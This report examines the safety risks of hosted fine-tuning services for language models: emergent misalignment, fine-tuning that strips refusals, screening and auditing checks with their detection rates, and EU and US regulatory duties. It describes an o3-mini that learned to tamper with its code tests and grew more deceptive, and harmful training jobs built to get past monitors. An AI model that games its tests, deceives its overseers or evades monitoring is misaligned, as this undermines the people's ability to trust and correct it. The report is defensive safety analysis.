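An ordinary supervised job is unlikely to cause emergent misalignment by accident. The experiments that produced it generally used thousands of examples with systematically wrong answers, whereas a customer who wants a useful model tries to supply correct ones. Other experiments by Wang and colleagues provide some of the most relevant evidence.

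| Training data for GPT-4o | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Correct advice or secure code | No |
| Health advice, 25% subtly wrong | Mild |
| Code, 75% insecure | Mild |
| Human-written code or answers, good or bad | Under 1%, not counting models that had become incoherent |
| Code that cheats on its tests | No, but more deception |

The fourth row is closest to what customers do. The human-written data included 6,000 insecure functions from real software, but these produced almost no misalignment in models that still answered coherently. So a company that trains a model on its old code probably won't make it malicious, even if the code has security flaws. Wang and colleagues warn that smaller shares of bad data than those in the table might still cause harm, and they don't rule out that more clearly malicious human-written data could cause misalignment.

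Customers seem more likely to encounter the incoherence. GPT-4o began to give odd and occasionally harmful answers after only five to ten training steps on human-written data, at a learning-rate multiplier of 0.2. One version trained on harmless Python functions gave incoherent answers 8% of the time and misaligned answers 2% of the time. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested urinating there every morning to assert dominance. Lightly rewriting the training answers with GPT-4o reduced the problem, which suggests that it came more from unfamiliar style than from bad content. These results also fit the 2023 finding that harmless data can weaken refusals.

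A customer could more plausibly make a model unsafe by accident with reinforcement fine-tuning, because it is easy to write a grader with a loophole. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to tamper with the tests for its code about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and it was more likely to remove safety checks. Providers that offer reinforcement fine-tuning should test for this kind of dishonesty even if the customer's prompts look harmless.

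Some customers also have good reasons to train on wrong answers. A school publisher might want plausible wrong options for quizzes, and a security company might want flawed code for its courses. The educational control suggests that stating the purpose in each training prompt would make this safer. Mixing in ordinary conversations may also help. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models trained on both bad advice and ordinary chat data showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%.

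Dangerous data is hard to recognise by reading it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading language models could predict which datasets would cause which kinds of misbehaviour. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A purpose-built system reached 0.80. The flawed datasets were designed to get past a monitor, so a customer's accidental errors might be easier to spot.

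No public figures show how many customers' models have become misaligned in this way. A provider could find out by asking a sample of finished models everyday questions like those Wang and colleagues used. Ordinary refusal tests are a poor substitute because they send harmful requests, while these models can give dangerous answers to harmless questions.

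## How far do checks on data and finished models narrow what is possible?

Many of the results so far apply to a hosted service only if the customer's data get past the host's checks. Those checks probably stop most careless or openly harmful jobs, but they do much worse against jobs designed to pass them. Even an experimental auditing system from 2025 caught only a little over half of such jobs. Checks therefore make it less likely that a customer will deploy an unsafe model, but they don't reliably rule out the most dangerous one.

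### The permitted and effective envelopes

The permitted envelope contains every model F(m, D, s) that the service's limits allow. Let c(D) be 1 if the training data pass screening and 0 if they fail, and let t(M) do the same for the test of a finished model M. The effective envelope is then

{M = F(m, D, s) : c(D) = 1 and t(M) = 1}.

A borderline model might pass a host's checks one day and fail the next, because hosts update their tests and models answer with some randomness. It is therefore more realistic to give each model a probability of passing than to label it a pass or a fail. That probability is close to 1 for a weather-lookup assistant and close to 0 for a model trained on a file of hate speech.

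Some safeguards don't fit this formula. Rules about who may use the service change how many people can choose from the envelope, but not its contents. Changes to the training method alter F itself, so the same data and settings produce a different model. Filters on a deployed model keep some of its answers from reaching the user without changing its weights.

### Who may use the service

To fine-tune a model, a Microsoft customer needs only an Azure subscription (free to create), a project, and the "Azure AI User" role. Roles like this control which employees can use an account, and don't help Microsoft judge whether the customer is trustworthy.

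Some models are open to fewer customers. GPT-5 was in private preview, and Microsoft gave new customers until March 31, 2026, to start fine-tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Microsoft said that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of those two models. OpenAI's wind-down also limits access to existing customers. Neither company presents these cut-offs as safety measures, but the remaining customers have a history that the host can check. Assessors can take this into account when estimating how many people will try to misuse the service, but they shouldn't when estimating how dangerous those people's models could be.

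### Screening the training data

Microsoft's published procedure for screening fine-tuning data covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so it predates fine-tuning for GPT-4.1, and the details may have changed. Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm during import. If a job fails, the customer isn't charged and gets a message that names the categories and asks them to fix the data and try again.

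Customers can't change the severity level at which a job fails, even if they have customised the content filters on their own deployments. Microsoft doesn't state the level, so outsiders can't work out which files would fail.

This screening should catch many files like the ten harmful examples from 2023, but it assesses the content of the text rather than its effect on the model. Ordinary instruction data weakened refusals in several experiments, and bad car advice made GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects. Neither kind of data is closely related to the four categories. Screening for violence may catch some text about weapons, but none of the four categories targets hacking or advanced biology, so the screening offers little protection against fine-tuning that adds harmful capabilities.

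Researchers have found that checks on data and finished models can be defeated. For *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) collected eight harmful datasets based on earlier research and ran them through OpenAI's moderation model, which flagged nothing in most of them. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases, which they had already used to train models on OpenAI's service, so the moderation model would probably do better on harmful files in general.

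### Changing the training itself

A host can also try to make training less damaging. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) reports that researchers proposed more than twenty defences in about a year. Some harden the model before customers train it, others add safety examples to the customer's training data or restrict how the weights can change, and a few repair the model afterwards.

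Hossain and colleagues compared several of these on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using rank-8 LoRA. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, while limiting how far the weights drift. Vaccine perturbs the model's internal signals during its original safety training, which should help refusals survive later changes. A host that didn't develop the model may be unable to use Vaccine, because it is applied before the host receives the model.

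The researchers used seven datasets, including news classification, maths problems and dialogue summaries, and replaced 0%, 5% or 30% of the examples with harmful ones. They sent each model harmful requests and used keyword matching to measure how often it failed to refuse. With 30% harmful data, the failure rate reached more than 62% without a defence, 58% with Vaccine and 49% with Lisa. Lisa did especially well on Alpaca, where it cut the rate from 38.5% to 18.6%.

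With clean data, Lisa raised the failure rate to 39%, compared with 12% to 25% for the other two. If most customers submit clean data, a host that applied Lisa to every job could make typical models less safe in order to limit the damage from a few bad ones. Keyword matching may overstate all these rates.

Neither defence reduced general ability much. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was about 46% both without a defence and with Lisa, and fell to 44% at worst with Vaccine. Hossain and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the customer's own task, which a host would want to know before imposing a defence on every customer.

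It is hard to say which defence is best, because more than 60% of the 24 that Hossain and colleagues reviewed had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other group used. Zhang and colleagues found that changes affecting safety lie along relatively few directions in the weights, so a host could try to block only changes in those directions. This might avoid some of Lisa's side effects.

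If a provider applies a defence to every fine-tuning job, it can use the same defence when it trains its own test models. The test results will then include the defence's benefit, so the provider doesn't have to guess how large it is.

### Testing the finished model

Microsoft tests the finished model in a simulated conversation, checking for the same four kinds of harmful content with the approach it uses for its base models. If the model fails, Microsoft names the categories it failed, suggests reviewing the data and resubmitting, and doesn't charge for the training. Microsoft doesn't say what rate of harmful answers it accepts.

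Microsoft logs only the final verdict, which protects customers' privacy but discards useful evidence about typical jobs. If it kept anonymous scores, it could see whether most models pass comfortably or only just.

OpenAI's 13 categories are broader and include propaganda, sensitive data and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI doesn't publish its pass marks either, and it tells customers to run their own evaluations. Many of them presumably used its Evals product for this, but OpenAI is closing Evals on November 30, 2026, and directs customers to another testing tool, Promptfoo.

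Both companies check whether a model gives harmful answers, not how capable it is. A model that has become better at hacking, or one with emergent misalignment, could pass if it still refuses the test requests.

The number of test prompts also affects how often a model that exceeds the limit will pass. Suppose a host allows at most 5% harmful answers in a category, and a model's true rate is 7%. The model would pass about 29% of tests with 100 prompts, but less than 1% of tests with 1,000. Using more prompts doesn't remove the variation that Fraser and colleagues found between training runs, but that variation matters less here because the host tests the same model the customer will use.

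### Auditing the whole job

Testing the finished model works better if the tester also knows what the customer trained it on. Egler and colleagues built an auditor from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, and gave it access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The auditor could choose examples to read, question both models and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

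They tested the auditor on eight harmful models and five benign ones, running 20 audits per model with each set of tools. The table shows how often the auditor caught the harmful models when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of benign models.

| What the auditor could do | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Run the standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
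| Read the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data, question both models and run the standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The same, but with a benchmark it could adapt to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use all the tools, including summaries of the full dataset | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Read the data and question both models, with ten audits and a final review | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The first row is closest to the final tests that Microsoft and OpenAI describe. Hosts already have the training data, so they could adapt their tests to each job, though they would have to let the auditor read customers' files.

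The 56.2% figure is fragile. A 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits, and all 100 audits were of the same five models. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same audits they reported results on. With no false alarms allowed, the auditor with every tool caught only 10 of 160 harmful cases instead of 90. The version with ten audits and a final review was steadier and still caught 49.4%. Newer models may be better auditors, but a host would need to measure that on its own service.

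Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One benign model, trained on text in Kashmiri, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. Egler and colleagues labelled models by the purpose of the training, so they counted a warning about this one as a mistake. A host that wants to stop unsafe models regardless of the customer's intent might want such a warning. Other warnings were less helpful. For example, the auditor gave high scores to a model trained on data about proteins and disease because it misclassified the data as false medical information.

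A basic audit, in which the auditor only read data and questioned the models, cost about $1, while the training cost $120 on average. This audit caught just 20.3% of harmful cases at a 1% false alarm rate. Running ten audits and a final review would probably cost a little over $10, which is affordable for a typical $120 job but far more than the cost of training on ten examples.

### The cost of false alarms

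If few customers are malicious, most warnings will be false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 jobs are malicious and the auditor performs as it did with all its tools. It would catch about 6 of the 10 and flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest jobs, so roughly 95% of its warnings would be wrong. Staff could review the roughly 106 flagged jobs, which would be much better for customers than automatic rejection.

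Unverified posts on OpenAI's customer forum describe how rejections affect customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses reported that a dataset had passed and later failed with identical settings. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* said OpenAI rejected a file even though its moderation model had flagged none of the entries. Another user complained that OpenAI blocked a dataset a month after they had invested time and money in it.

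Hosts that lose customers this way have a reason to loosen their thresholds. If they don't publish the thresholds, nobody outside will know that the checks now allow more than they did before.

### Filters and monitoring in use

Once a customer deploys a model, the host can check individual requests and answers. Microsoft applies default filters to all its Azure OpenAI models except Whisper, which transcribes speech. The filters cover the four categories from its fine-tuning checks, copyrighted material, and attempts to manipulate the model through the prompt. Because they check real requests, they can catch a problem that the test conversation missed. Customers can create their own filter settings, so an assessment should use the weakest settings Microsoft would allow, not the defaults.

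OpenAI also monitors use over time. According to its *Safety checks*, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. OpenAI can block a single user if the customer labels requests with a user identifier, which OpenAI recommends but doesn't require.

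OpenAI currently focuses this enforcement on suspicious biology and chemistry, subjects that the tests of finished models cover poorly. But OpenAI says the system applies to GPT-5 and later models, while customers on its own platform fine-tune older ones such as GPT-4.1. Customers fine-tune GPT-5 through Microsoft, which doesn't send their logs to OpenAI. Unless the companies have other arrangements, this monitoring may miss the fine-tuned models where it would be most useful.

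### How much credit a check deserves

The credit a check deserves depends on the harm in question. Suppose ten people each submit a job as hard to spot as those in the auditing study, and the auditor catches each with a probability of 56.2%, independently of the others. On average, between four and five jobs get through. The chance of stopping all ten is

0.562¹⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. For harm that adds up over many users, such as hateful text, the auditor removes more than half of the problem. If one success could cause a disaster, it removes hardly any of the risk. To stop all ten jobs with a probability of 90%, it would have to catch about 99% of them.

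An assessment of deliberate misuse should therefore credit a check only with a detection rate measured for its current version, on jobs designed to get past it. Microsoft and OpenAI give no such rates in their documentation. They could measure them internally by submitting jobs they know to be harmful, as Egler and colleagues did. Without such a measurement, it is safer to assume that a determined customer can achieve anything the fine-tuning limits allow.

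Checks can be more reliable for ordinary customers, who aren't trying to hide anything. A standard refusal test should catch many models that have accidentally become less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the provider still needs to know how large the drop in refusals must be for the test to detect it.

The host's response to a failure also matters. Microsoft's messages help honest customers correct their data. If the host also reviews accounts with repeated failures, a moderate detection rate becomes more useful against someone who needs many jobs, though less so if the auditor misses the same problem in all of them.

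### Can testing every finished model replace testing in advance?

By the time a model is finished, the host has the data, the settings and the model itself, so it doesn't need to predict what customers will train. The number of models is also limited. If hundreds of customers each produced a few dozen models, auditing them all at $10 each would cost perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars at most.

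This could replace much of the advance testing for lost refusals in ordinary fine-tuning jobs, provided the host tests every checkpoint that a customer can deploy. Some advance testing would still be needed to measure how well the checkpoint test works. Egler and colleagues could calculate a detection rate only because they had deliberately trained harmful models. A host that never does this can't tell how many unsafe models pass its test.

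Dangerous capability is harder to check for, because few hosts could run tests as elaborate as those in OpenAI's gpt-oss study on every customer's model. They could instead run those tests once for each starting model, after training it as a capable attacker would, and use simpler tests on customers' jobs to look for signs that someone is attempting similar training.

The provider also has to decide whether to offer a model for fine-tuning before there are any customer-trained versions to test.

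## What do laws, codes and company frameworks ask providers to test?

EU law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. A voluntary code explains how, and says testers should try to get as much out of a model as the people likely to misuse it could, fine-tuning it if necessary. Neither the law nor the code lists which fine-tuning jobs to test. The developer keeps its legal duty when customers fine-tune the model, and a customer takes over only by using far more compute than Microsoft allows for one job. US federal guidance recommends similar tests but is not binding.

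### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could do large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that used less.

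The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties last for the model's whole lifecycle. The European Commission counts any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of that lifecycle, so the assessment doesn't end at release.

Some models that customers can fine-tune may be too small for these rules to apply. OpenAI and AWS don't publish the training compute of GPT-4.1 nano or Nova Micro, but either model could fall below 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of smaller general-purpose models mainly have to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

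A provider can argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, but the European Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason. Screening customers' training data therefore wouldn't exempt a provider from the duties, though the provider could count it among its efforts to reduce the risk.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so it should qualify for the extra time, but OpenAI plans to shut down the fine-tuned versions on its own platform in January 2027, more than six months before that deadline. GPT-5 came out a few days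 after the cut-off and gets no extra time.

### Fine-tuning in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out in detail what a provider should do to meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it in groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and companies that don't sign it can show by other means that they comply with the law. They can expect more questions, though, including about modifications made to their models.

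The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, but these are unlikely to include minor changes in behavior, such as a customer's chatbot becoming slightly ruder.

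The chapter covers fine-tuned versions of a model. Samwald and colleagues define "model" to include "versions fine-tuned for different purposes". For risk assessment, the word covers every version that contributes to the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A signatory that tests only the model it originally released could therefore miss versions that belong in its assessment.

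The most important requirement for fine-tuning is that signatories use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, so that they don't underestimate what a model can do. The Code's examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time per answer. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in each risk scenario. They must also test the model the way they expect people to use it, for instance with the same tools.

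How much fine-tuning this involves depends on the scenario. If the misuse actor is a novice with a Microsoft account, a tester could meet the standard with ordinary hosted jobs. If it is a well-funded group with trained biologists and programmers, a few jobs at default settings would be much too weak a test. The company writes the scenarios, so it could make its tests easier by assuming unskilled attackers. However, it must describe its risk modelling and elicitation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the Office can object.

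Samwald and colleagues quantify an attacker's resources only in their cybersecurity rules. Among the threats companies should consider is a group about as capable as ten experienced professionals that spends several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This describes people trying to steal a model's weights, and the Code doesn't apply it to fine-tuning. As a rough comparison, €1 million would pay for thousands of hosted jobs at the $120 average in the auditing study by Egler and colleagues, but it is less than the attacker's budget in OpenAI's open-weight study.

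Safeguards also have to withstand fine-tuning attacks, given how the provider distributes the model. The more a provider relies on a safeguard when it judges a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test that safeguard. Based on the 2023 experiments, a provider that lets customers fine-tune the model would find it hard to meet the requirement to withstand attacks with refusals alone. It would have to rely on something else, such as data screening or limited access, and test that under attack as well.

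Signatories must leave a safety margin even after this testing. Samwald and colleagues don't specify its size, but it must allow for three kinds of error: testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, the model may improve after the assessment, and people may get around its safeguards. Hosted fine-tuning makes all three more likely, so a provider that offers it should presumably leave a wider margin than one that only lets customers send prompts.

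A provider may also have to repeat its assessment when it opens an existing model to fine-tuning. Under the Code, signatories update their report on a model if its capabilities, tendencies or affordances (which include its access to tools and the way the company releases it) change materially. If the company changes the model deliberately and plans to put the changed version on the market, it must complete the full assessment before doing so. The Code doesn't mention the launch of a fine-tuning service as an example, but giving customers a way to remove refusals would seem to be a material change.

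Under the Code, a signatory can skip certain steps, such as evaluation by outside experts, for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Any model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the new assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no other reason to think it unsafe. GPT-4.1 could qualify as a reference. The two models must not differ in any known way that would materially raise the risk, so a provider shouldn't use this shortcut if customers can fine-tune its model but not the reference.

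### What counts as "reasonably foreseeable"?

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" appears repeatedly in these texts, but Samwald and colleagues do not define it in their glossary. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes the phrase, covering negative effects that are actual or reasonably foreseeable. Under the Code, a company should consider what software others may build around its model and how much computing power they may have, as far as it can reasonably foresee. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold.

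The European Commission comes closest to applying the phrase to fine-tuning when it says that a developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how the systemic risk changes if someone else modifies its model using more than a third of the original training compute. Developers may also be unable to foresee the effects of some smaller modifications. For example, GPT-4o gave advice about urination after training on harmless Python functions, which would have been hard to predict.

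However, developers can foresee types of modification without knowing the details of each. Researchers have published evidence since 2023 that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can remove a model's refusals, and the Code mentions fine-tuning attacks. A company that sells fine-tuning would have trouble convincing a regulator that it hadn't thought of customers doing this. It would have a better case if a customer used an unknown method, or collected specialist data that the company had no reason to think anyone could obtain. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the AI Act means.

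### When does a customer become the provider?

A customer who changes a model enough becomes the provider of the modified version, with the legal duties that go with it. The European Commission considers this to happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses a compute test:

C_modification > ⅓ × C_original.

By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × T, the number of weights N is the same on both sides and cancels out. The test is then roughly whether the customer's token passes exceed a third of those in the original training. (With LoRA, the customer would need about 50% more, because each token pass takes less compute.)

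For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, so the threshold of one third would be about 183 billion. One job at Microsoft's limit of 2 billion token passes would reach about 1% of that threshold, while a chain of 100 such jobs would slightly exceed it. When the researchers tried to teach the models a missing subject, they used 305 million token passes, about 1/600 of the threshold. Leading commercial models have probably trained on far more data, which would raise the threshold accordingly.

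Customers usually don't know how much compute the developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the European Commission replaces the original model's compute with a fixed number. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. The table compares these values with the earlier estimates for a model with 100 billion weights.

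| Fine-tuning | Compute (FLOP) | Share of threshold, systemic risk | Share of threshold, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job at Microsoft's limit | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.036% | 3.6% |
| 100 chained jobs at the limit | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3.6% | 360% |
| 3,000 chained jobs at the limit | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 108% | 10,800% |

For a model with systemic risk, a customer would need nearly 2,800 full jobs in a row to reach the threshold. If each took the 30 days that Microsoft allows, the chain would last well over 200 years. For other models, 28 full jobs would be enough, which is conceivable for a determined company with a large budget. The guidelines don't make clear whether a chain of jobs counts as one modification or many. Counting each job separately would make the test easy to avoid, so adding them up seems more sensible.

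Reinforcement fine-tuning may use more of this allowance than Microsoft's token count suggests. The European Commission counts compute used to generate private training data toward the total for a model with systemic risk, even if the developer later discards the data. If a model writes 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The same should apply to the answers a model writes during reinforcement fine-tuning and to the discarded attempts in expert iteration. Compute used to test a model doesn't count.

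The threshold is a poor guide to whether a job makes a model less safe. A job with 50 examples of 500 tokens, run for three epochs, uses about one 74-millionth of the fallback value for models with systemic risk, yet a job of that size can remove most of a model's refusals. The European Commission chose compute because it is fairly easy to estimate, and the Commission expects few customers to reach the threshold at present. It also treats the test as indicative, so a regulator could in principle argue that a small job had significantly changed a model's systemic risk and made the customer its provider. This seems unlikely in practice, because the Commission says in its answers to common questions that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

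A customer who did cross the line with a systemic-risk model would have to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for such models, including evaluation. The original developer would not necessarily be free of its own. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the guidelines as meaning that both may have to comply. Below the threshold, the customer has no duty under these rules to assess the model, which leaves the developer as the only company that does. (A customer who builds an AI product on the model may have separate duties for that product.)

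### Who is responsible when developer and host differ?

The compute test applies when someone other than the developer modifies a model. With hosted fine-tuning, it is debatable whether the customer or the host is the modifier, because the customer chooses the data but the host runs the training and keeps the weights. The European Commission says in a footnote that this must be decided case by case. It suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor when fine-tuning is done through an online service.

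OpenAI controls the weights on its own platform, so there is a good argument that OpenAI itself modifies the model when it runs a customer's fine-tuning job. The fine-tuned version would then be part of the original model's lifecycle, and OpenAI would be responsible for assessing it no matter how much compute the job used.

When a customer fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through Microsoft, the weights are on Microsoft's servers, which could make Microsoft the modifier. But its customers' fine-tuning jobs are far too small to make it the provider of the resulting models. Hosting alone doesn't make it the provider either. When a company develops a model and uploads it to a repository run by someone else, the European Commission considers the developer to be the provider. OpenAI therefore most likely remains responsible for assessing the systemic risk of GPT-4.1, even though Microsoft sets the limits and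 runs the checks.

OpenAI should include Microsoft's service in its assessment because the Code requires safeguards that suit the way a company distributes its model. Closing its own fine-tuning platform won't change this while Microsoft still offers fine-tuning. If OpenAI relies on Microsoft's checks to keep the risk acceptable, it also needs evidence that they work.

OpenAI may find that evidence hard to get, since Microsoft doesn't send it customers' logs or content. Samwald and colleagues recognise that providers may need agreements to share information with licensees and companies that modify their models, and allow for protecting sensitive information. Under such an agreement, Microsoft could tell OpenAI its maximum settings, the measured detection rates of its checks, and how many jobs fail each check, without sharing customers' files. The two companies may already have a private agreement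 like this.

The case is simpler for AWS's Nova models, because AWS both develops and hosts them. For an open-weight model such as Llama 3.3, Meta can't control what hosts allow, and anyone can download the model anyway. Testing that assumes an attacker has the full weights therefore already covers everything a host's customers could do.

### US guidance on misuse

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more direct advice on whether to offer fine-tuning at all. Its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives voluntary guidelines for preventing deliberate misuse, mainly by reducing risk before release. The guidelines cover models with at least tens of billions of weights that are highly capable at dangerous tasks, or that someone "could easily" modify to become so. A model that refuses dangerous requests can still be covered.

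NIST advises developers to consider when it is appropriate to let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. It warns that customers could train on data about dangerous tasks or make the model refuse less often. It lists possible countermeasures, including using training methods that make safeguards harder to remove and limiting risky features to more trustworthy users.

NIST recommends that capability tests elicit the model's best performance through prompts, software tools, fine-tuning or other means. Developers can start with automated tests that need few resources and move on to more demanding ones if the results suggest a risk or are inconclusive. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the results. NIST's approach is more flexible than the Code, which requires signatories to match the attacker's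 elicitation.

Tests of safeguards should consider each level of access an attacker might have, from a limited online service to the model's weights, to find the lowest level at which testers succeed. If testers can't get useful help with an attack by prompting a model but can after fine-tuning it on the hosted service, the developer knows that the service creates the problem and can restrict fine-tuning without withdrawing the model. If testers succeed with prompts alone, tighter limits on fine-tuning won't solve the problem.

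NIST also suggests a margin of safety, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. Unlike the Code, NIST asks developers to focus on the risk a model adds beyond the tools attackers already have. That could matter for the older models on hosted services. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1, for example, may add little risk if a freely downloadable model can help with an attack just as well.

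NIST says that hosting platforms can monitor for misuse, and that developers should ask the companies that distribute their models to do so and to share what they learn. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, still refers to the document as a draft. The guidance is voluntary, but US states can pass binding laws, so a provider may still have legal duties in the United States.

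| Text | Status in October 2026 | Main relevance to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Binding and enforceable; models from before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027 | Provider must evaluate the model and reduce its risks throughout its lifecycle |
| European Commission's guidelines | Not binding on providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them | Customer becomes a provider above a third of the original compute |
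| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary way to demonstrate compliance | Elicitation must match likely attackers; safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks |
| NIST's guidelines | Voluntary; second draft | Test with fine-tuning and at each level of access; consider whether to offer fine-tuning |

### Company frameworks and system cards

AI companies also write their own safety frameworks, which describe how they test models and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires its signatories to write one. The framework must define measurable levels of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards needed at each. It must also specify when the company will run quick tests between full assessments, for reasons such as more computing power, wider access for users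 or new affordances. The company has to review the framework at least once a year.

The Code doesn't list a fine-tuning policy among a framework's required contents. Signatories still have to follow the Code's rules on elicitation and fine-tuning attacks, so they can't leave fine-tuning out of their tests just because their framework doesn't mention it. The framework's wording matters more for a company that hasn't signed, especially on whether testers have to fine-tune the model and how much skill, money and access they should assume an attacker has.

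OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is an example of both. OpenAI reported the results in the model card (also called a system card), the document a company publishes to describe a model and its safety tests. But OpenAI was about to release the weights, so it had to plan for attackers with complete control over training. The study doesn't show that OpenAI runs similar tests before it lets customers fine-tune a closed model, or that Anthropic or Google does.

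A system card for a model on a hosted service would be more useful if it reported fine-tuning tests run within the service's limits. Readers would need to know the starting model, the training data and settings, and the scores for refusals and dangerous capabilities before and after training. It would also help to know whether the testers' data had to pass the same checks as customers' data.

A company may have run such tests even if its system card doesn't include the results. Under the Code, the company sends its detailed report to the AI Office. The report must explain how testers elicited the model's abilities, compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk,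 and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

Signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as no riskier than a safe reference model. Evaluators can use the second version to measure what a customer might gain by removing refusals, without fine-tuning the model themselves. They would still need training access to find out what a customer could add by fine-tuning.

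## Should testing target the worst permitted modification or typical jobs?

Providers need both kinds of test, because either alone would miss serious harm. Random samples of customers' jobs would hardly ever include a catastrophic model, so a provider has to search for one deliberately. But ordinary jobs probably produce more unsafe models than hostile jobs do, and some of those models fail in ways that a tester who thinks like an attacker wouldn't check for.

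### Maximum harm and average harm

The harm a model does depends on who uses it. A clinic's note-writing assistant may be willing to explain how to make a nerve agent, but this does no harm if nobody at the clinic asks. Let h(M, u) therefore be the expected harm from model M in the hands of user u. Worst-case assessment looks for the maximum over the permitted envelope E and all plausible users U:

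R_worst = max h(M, u), for M in E and u in U.

Typical-job assessment estimates an average over the jobs that customers actually run. If there are N jobs, and job i puts model Mᵢ in the hands of user uᵢ, the average is

R_typical = [h(M₁, u₁) + h(M₂, u₂) + … + h(M_N, u_N)] ÷ N.

If 9,999 models do no harm and one does $1 million of harm, the average is $100 per model, so a low average doesn't rule out a disastrous model. A provider that can establish a low maximum harm per model knows that the average is low too, though many small harms can still add up to a large total.

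Nobody can measure h directly, so testers use scores for refusals and dangerous tasks instead. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning and similar changes, defines the worst case as the maximum damage across a range of attacks and training settings. It counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. The second condition rules out broken models, which can score badly on refusals without being dangerous. The framework assumes attackers have the weights, so a host would have to restrict the search to attacks its service allows.

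### The case for testing the worst case

Hostile customers can try one dataset after another until one works, even if it is one that ordinary customers would rarely submit. An average over past jobs is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker will do next.

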